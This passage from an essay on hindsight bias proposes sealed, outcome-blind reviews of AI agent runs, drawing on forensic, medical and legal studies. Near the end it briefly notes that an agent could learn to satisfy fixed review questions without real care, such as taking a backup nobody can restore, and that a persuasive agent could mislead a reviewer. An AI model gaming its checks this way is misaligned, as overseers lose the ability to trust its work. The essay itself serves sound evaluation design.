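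*Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, a recent experiment by Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, is a partial exception. The participants, 52 first-year psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who worked with offenders, read half a page about a young man who had murdered his mother and rated, from 0 to 100, the risk that he would reoffend after leaving prison. One group read only this description. A second group also read that he had gone on to commit a violent offence. A third group read the same text as the second but was told to leave the later offence out of the rating because nobody could have known about it at the time.

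| Average risk rating | No outcome | Outcome | Outcome, with instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57.4 | 78.5 | 63.9 |
| Professionals | 44.6 | 49.7 | 45.2 |

The instruction removed about two-thirds of the effect on the students. But each group had fewer than 20 students, and the 95% interval for the reduction, based on the published figures, is about 2 to 27 points, so the instruction could have removed almost none of the effect or all of it.

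Perhaps the instruction worked here, when a similar one barely helped Fischhoff's students, because the students who read about the new offence hadn't realised they were supposed to ignore it. A man's later violence is good evidence of how dangerous he was, so it's sensible to use it unless told not to. If that's the explanation, the instruction mainly clarified the question, which is still useful because many review forms are vague. "Given what the agent could have found out by three o'clock, was it right to run the merge?" is a better question than "Was the merge a good decision?"

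The professionals hardly reacted to the outcome, and Weber and colleagues suggest that specialist training and constant scrutiny by lawyers and judges had protected them. The evidence that the professionals were less susceptible is weak. The 95% interval for the outcome's effect on them runs from about −10 to 20 points, and the difference between them and the students could be chance (p is about 0.08, calculated from the published results). The anesthesiologists and audit supervisors were also experienced, yet the outcome clearly affected their ratings.

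### Arguing for what didn't happen

According to Gordon, the correction that has worked most consistently in laboratories is making people explain how things could have turned out differently. Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which one was correct. Those who had to write down a reason for each diagnosis showed hindsight bias less often than those who didn't. The writing seems to matter, since simply asking people to consider alternatives has no effect.

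Explaining how a study could have come out the other way reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it. In Slovic and Fischhoff's work on scientific results, people who did this still showed some bias, as Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) recount in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*. Munnich and colleagues ran two similar experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 students, and found little hindsight bias. They suspect this is because all their participants had to explain an alternative result, but the experiments can't confirm it because no group skipped that exercise.

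Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Sanna and colleagues (2002) asked people about the war between the British and the Gurkhas, which Fischhoff had also used. People who had to list two thoughts about a different ending found that ending more likely, while people who had to list ten found it less likely. They apparently took the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that the war was unlikely to have ended differently. After a failed merge, a review form might therefore ask for only two ways the billing job could have survived.

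The technique also failed in an experiment with professional judges who were evaluating auditors. Gordon reports the researchers' guess that judges are so used to reasoning backwards from known results that they resist imagining other results. If so, the technique might also fail with engineers who investigate incidents for a living, but this inference rests on a single experiment and a guess about why the technique failed there.

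Guilbault and colleagues averaged results across studies and found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in studies that didn't. This is a reason to expect modest benefits from corrections, but it doesn't overturn the result with the neuropsychologists. The average combines useless warnings with better techniques, and it compares different studies rather than people within the same study.

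### Training

More studies have tested training, though few of them concern hindsight. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Training reduced biases in general by g = 0.26, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.39 (g is a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples). At that effect size, a randomly chosen trained student would show less bias than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time.

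That figure is probably optimistic. Every trial had a high or unclear risk of bias in its methods, and it's uncertain whether the benefits last outside the classroom. Fasolo and colleagues describe a training game that reduced six biases for up to three months, but hindsight bias wasn't one of them. Weber and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which specialised training didn't reduce hindsight bias in ordinary adults.

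### Judging two runs side by side

Another approach is to let the reviewer compare cases. When Kneer and Machery's participants rated two mothers who had each left a child by the bath, most gave both the same ratings, although only one child had drowned.

Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, also expected people to give less weight to outcomes when they judged two cases together, but found the opposite. Their participants judged someone whose fair intentions had led to a bad outcome, someone whose selfish intentions had led to a good one, or both together. Those who judged both gave more weight to the outcomes than those who judged only one. The same happened when participants recommended how to divide money between investment managers.

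One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, has since been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Her three co-authors say on Many Co-Authors, a website about who handled the data in her joint papers, that she wasn't involved in collecting the data for any of these experiments.

The two results are compatible. The mothers had behaved identically, so comparing them made it obvious that they differed only in luck. In the experiments by Sezer and colleagues, the two people differed in both intentions and results, and results may be easier to compare than intentions. Comparison can also help when results are what matter. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman (2016) found that evaluators relied more on individual performance when they compared candidates, and more on group stereotypes when they judged them one at a time.

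This matters for training because developers often ask raters to choose the better of two answers or runs. Suppose one agent took a backup, tested the merge on a copy and still broke the billing job, while another skipped both steps and broke nothing. A rater who sees both runs with their results may well prefer the careless one. In their last experiment, Sezer and colleagues made the intentions more prominent before revealing the outcomes, which helped people judging both cases. So developers who use pairs could have raters compare the agents' decisions before showing them how either run ended.

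### Hiding the outcome

Reviewers can't be swayed by an outcome they don't know, but outcomes are hard to hide. Hugh and Dekker give the example of X-rays in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*. A lawyer can send an expert the films without saying what happened to the patient, but the expert knows that lawyers don't send films of healthy people. One radiologist reported thinking only, "what was missed on these films?" Someone would have to slip the films unannounced into a stack of routine ones to recreate the original situation. One pathologist recommended something similar for disputed smear tests. Hugh and Dekker call that practice "utopian" and write that Australian courts almost never see it.

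Hiding the outcome is easier with agents. A company can copy a log, delete everything after the merge command and mix it with hundreds of others. But reviewers may still guess the outcome from the way the company chose the runs. Suppose it sends them only the 125 failures from the thousand database changes in the earlier example. A reviewer who knows this and the success rates can infer that 80% of the changes were careless before opening any logs. If the company adds 125 successful changes at random, the careless share falls to about 63%, and the reviewer no longer knows which changes failed. To bring the share down to 50%, as it was among all thousand changes, the company would have to add all 875 successes, which means seven extra reviews for every failure. The company can avoid the problem by choosing the runs before the results come in.

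Gordon describes a way to hide the outcome from reviewers even when everyone in charge already knows it. Many Israelis regard the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War as a gross intelligence failure. In one training exercise, intelligence cadets estimate the chance of an attack from reports much like those available at the time, with the details disguised so that the cadets don't recognise the case. Year after year, they fail to predict the war. Gordon heard this from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps, so it's an anecdote, and cadets may be worse at the job than the original analysts. But the method is sensible, and a company could do something similar by giving three developers from another team the log of the failed merge, cut off before the command, to see whether any of them worries about billing.

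When the only available reviewer already knows the outcome, it may help to show them what the decision maker was paying attention to. Caltech's *Reducing 20/20 Hindsight Bias* describes an experiment in which people who had first seen a clear photograph greatly overestimated how many others would spot the person in a blurred version. In Wu, Shimojo and colleagues' *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, showing these evaluators where viewers who hadn't seen the clear version had looked reduced the error. A log could highlight the files that the agent had read before the merge, though nobody seems to have tested whether this makes verdicts fairer.

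### Releasing information in stages

Forensic scientists have a related problem, because a suspect's fingerprint can influence what an examiner sees in a smudged print from the crime scene. In 2015 Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene print and records its details before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can then revise the first analysis, within limits, but has to document any change.

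A study by Ulery and colleagues (2015) suggests why the record is worth keeping. They had 170 examiners mark the details of a crime-scene print before and during its comparison with a second print. In about 90% of the matches they declared, the examiners had added or removed details during the comparison. Many of these changes may have been improvements, since a comparison can draw attention to real details. But in the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching details after seeing the second print, which nobody could have known without the first record.

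Reviewers of agents need a further rule about which kinds of later information can justify changing a verdict. A suspect's fingerprint is evidence about the question the examiner has to answer, but the failure of a billing job may not be evidence about whether the merge was a sensible decision.

### Rules that change the standard

Courts often judge past decisions, and some legal rules try to protect those decisions from hindsight. In Graham v. Connor (1989), police had handcuffed and injured Dethorne Graham, a diabetic having an insulin reaction, after an officer saw him hurry out of a shop where, it turned out, nothing had happened. The US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an officer's use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, not "with the 20/20 vision of hindsight".

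The business judgment rule protects company directors differently. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, presume that directors were properly informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision would benefit the company. A shareholder who can't rebut this presumption will usually lose, however badly the decision turned out. The court mostly examines how the directors decided and doesn't judge whether they chose well. Under Graham, by contrast, the jury has to decide whether the officer acted reasonably while trying to ignore what it has learned since.

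People seem to find that hard. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Participants were told to consider precautions necessary if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who didn't know whether a flood would happen, 24% thought precautions were necessary. Of those who learned that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent, and an explicit instruction to avoid hindsight bias made almost no difference (56%). The experiment didn't involve police officers, but it gives little reason to think jurors can do what Graham requires.

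Judges did better in an experiment by Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), which Gordon describes. They decided whether police had probable cause, meaning good enough grounds, to search without a warrant. Those who learned that the search had found evidence gave higher estimates of how likely it had been to do so, but they made about the same legal rulings as judges who didn't know the result. The researchers suspect that judges rely on rules of thumb, for example about how to treat an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs. Judges also decide on warrants before a search takes place, so they may have formed standards that don't depend on the result.

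If that explanation is right, specific questions should protect a verdict better than a general instruction to be fair. A company could ask reviewers whether the agent confirmed which database it was changing, took a backup, tested the merge on a copy and searched for other programs that use the customer table. Knowing that the billing job failed doesn't change the answers to the first three questions, but it could easily affect the fourth, because the reviewer has to decide how thorough the search should have been.

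The company also has to choose the questions in advance. Hugh and Dekker warn that experts often search for a guideline after the event and use it to condemn a doctor. In one case, a diabetic patient developed an infection after a toe operation and lost the lower part of a leg. An expert called the surgeon negligent for not adding a drug that a handbook recommended for diabetic foot infections. According to Hugh and Dekker, one of whom gave an expert opinion in the case, that advice applied to later stages of infection, and the surgeon's first choice had been appropriate. Someone investigating a failed merge could probably find a broken rule in a long engineering manual too.

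An agent could learn to satisfy fixed questions without being careful, for example by taking a backup that nobody could restore. Gordon also points out that such tests are better suited to judging behaviour than to learning from experience, because learning often means changing the test. After a merge fails, a company can add a question about billing for future merges without using it to judge the failed one.

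### A sealed verdict on the customer merge

A company could combine several of these corrections. Suppose the agent merges the customer records at three o'clock and the billing job fails at midnight. Before anyone knows the result, software selects the run for review because the agent is changing a live database. The software copies the log up to the merge command and leaves out everything after it, including the agent's closing summary.

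At half past three, a developer who didn't assign the task reads the copy. The developer rates the decision from 1 to 5, estimates the chance of a serious fault, gives reasons, and lists any check the agent should have made first. The software stores these answers as a sealed verdict.

The next morning, the developer learns that the billing job failed, then gives a second verdict. Anyone who changes the rating has to justify the change with new information about what the agent knew or could reasonably have found out before the merge. The failure alone isn't enough. This requirement is Baron and Hershey's test for when an outcome should count. It also applies after a success, so a careless run can't get a higher rating just because nothing broke.

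The table shows how an investigation might affect the second verdict, using invented ratings.

| | Sealed verdict | Second verdict: the agent had no way to discover the billing job | Second verdict: the agent had opened a file that listed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Chance of a serious fault, given what the agent could know | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| New information about the decision | – | None | What the file said, which was missing from the log |

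If the agent couldn't have discovered the job, the company still repairs the billing, documents the job and treats similar merges as riskier. But it doesn't use the failure to train the agent away from a sound procedure. Rerunning the merge wouldn't show whether the procedure was sound, because every rerun would contain the same hidden job. If the agent had opened a file that listed the job, the sealed verdict was too generous and should change.

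The hardest case is when the file's contents were in the log and the developer skimmed past them. After the failure, the line about billing seems impossible to miss. The developer may have been careless the first time, or the line may have been one of hundreds that nobody would have noticed. The company could give the shortened log to a second developer who hasn't heard about the failure. If that person also misses the line, the agent's mistake looks more forgivable.

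Sealed forecasts also let a company learn from outcomes without rejudging each decision. Suppose reviewers give each of 100 unrelated merges a 5% chance of a serious fault. If the forecasts are right, about five merges should fail, and ten or more would fail only about 3% of the time. Ten failures would therefore suggest that the reviewers are too optimistic, while any single failure would be very weak evidence of that.

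### What the design costs and what it can't fix

Most of the work is reading. If the first verdict takes 15 minutes and the second takes 5, then reviewing 1,000 changes takes about 333 hours. Reviewing a random tenth would take about 33 hours but include only 12 or 13 of the 125 failures. The company might therefore require sealed verdicts for its most dangerous commands and sample the rest.

Sealing must not stop anyone from preventing harm. A developer who reads the log at half past three and realises that the merge will break billing has to raise the alarm immediately. If someone then fixes the job before midnight, the run can no longer test the forecast, but preventing the failure matters more.

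Some evidence supports keeping the reviewer's reasons as well as the rating. In two studies that Gordon reports, including Davies (1987), *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective*, people remembered their forecasts with less hindsight bias when they got back the notes they had made while forecasting. But they were remembering their own predictions, and the notes may have worked only as a reminder. Nobody has shown that notes make people fairer when they judge someone else's decision.

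Sealing a verdict before the outcome is known may not make the second rating fairer. In the audit experiments, supervisors who had approved an investigation still marked it down when it found nothing. The main advantage of sealing is that the company keeps the first rating. If runs with the same sealed rating get lower second ratings after failures than after successes, and the reviewers' stated reasons don't justify the gap, the company can see the bias and train the agent on the sealed ratings instead.

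Sealing a verdict would preserve any mistakes the reviewer made. The reviewer may have believed a persuasive agent, rejected an unusual but sound method, or clicked through the form as carelessly as people click through permission prompts. Some reviewers may also repeat a rating that should change because they want to seem consistent. Students in the bypass study often repeated their ratings.

The design also depends on where the company cuts the log. At PocketOS, an investigator could have cut it just before the deletion, or earlier, when the agent found the access token. Choosing the cut after a failure brings hindsight back, because people will choose the step they already suspect. A rule set beforehand, such as requiring a sealed verdict before every command that changes live data, avoids this but can miss a bad decision made earlier in the run. It also can't be used to decide who should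 pay for the damage.

No published experiment seems to have tested the whole procedure on people reviewing AI agents. Waypoint saves the approved plan but no rating or forecast, and Liu and colleagues' comparison of early and late ratings used AI judges.

A direct test would randomly assign developers to sealed or ordinary reviews of the same merge, and randomly tell them that it had succeeded or failed. Developers would give the sealed ratings before learning the result, so the researchers would compare those ratings with the ratings of experts who had studied the decision without knowing how it ended. They would also measure how far the final verdicts after success and failure differed in each kind of review. Suppose the gap in ordinary reviews is one standard deviation, about what Brazel and his co-authors found among audit supervisors, and sealing halves it. The researchers would then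 need about 125 developers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. The audit study that found no benefit from a better budget note had about 22 per group.
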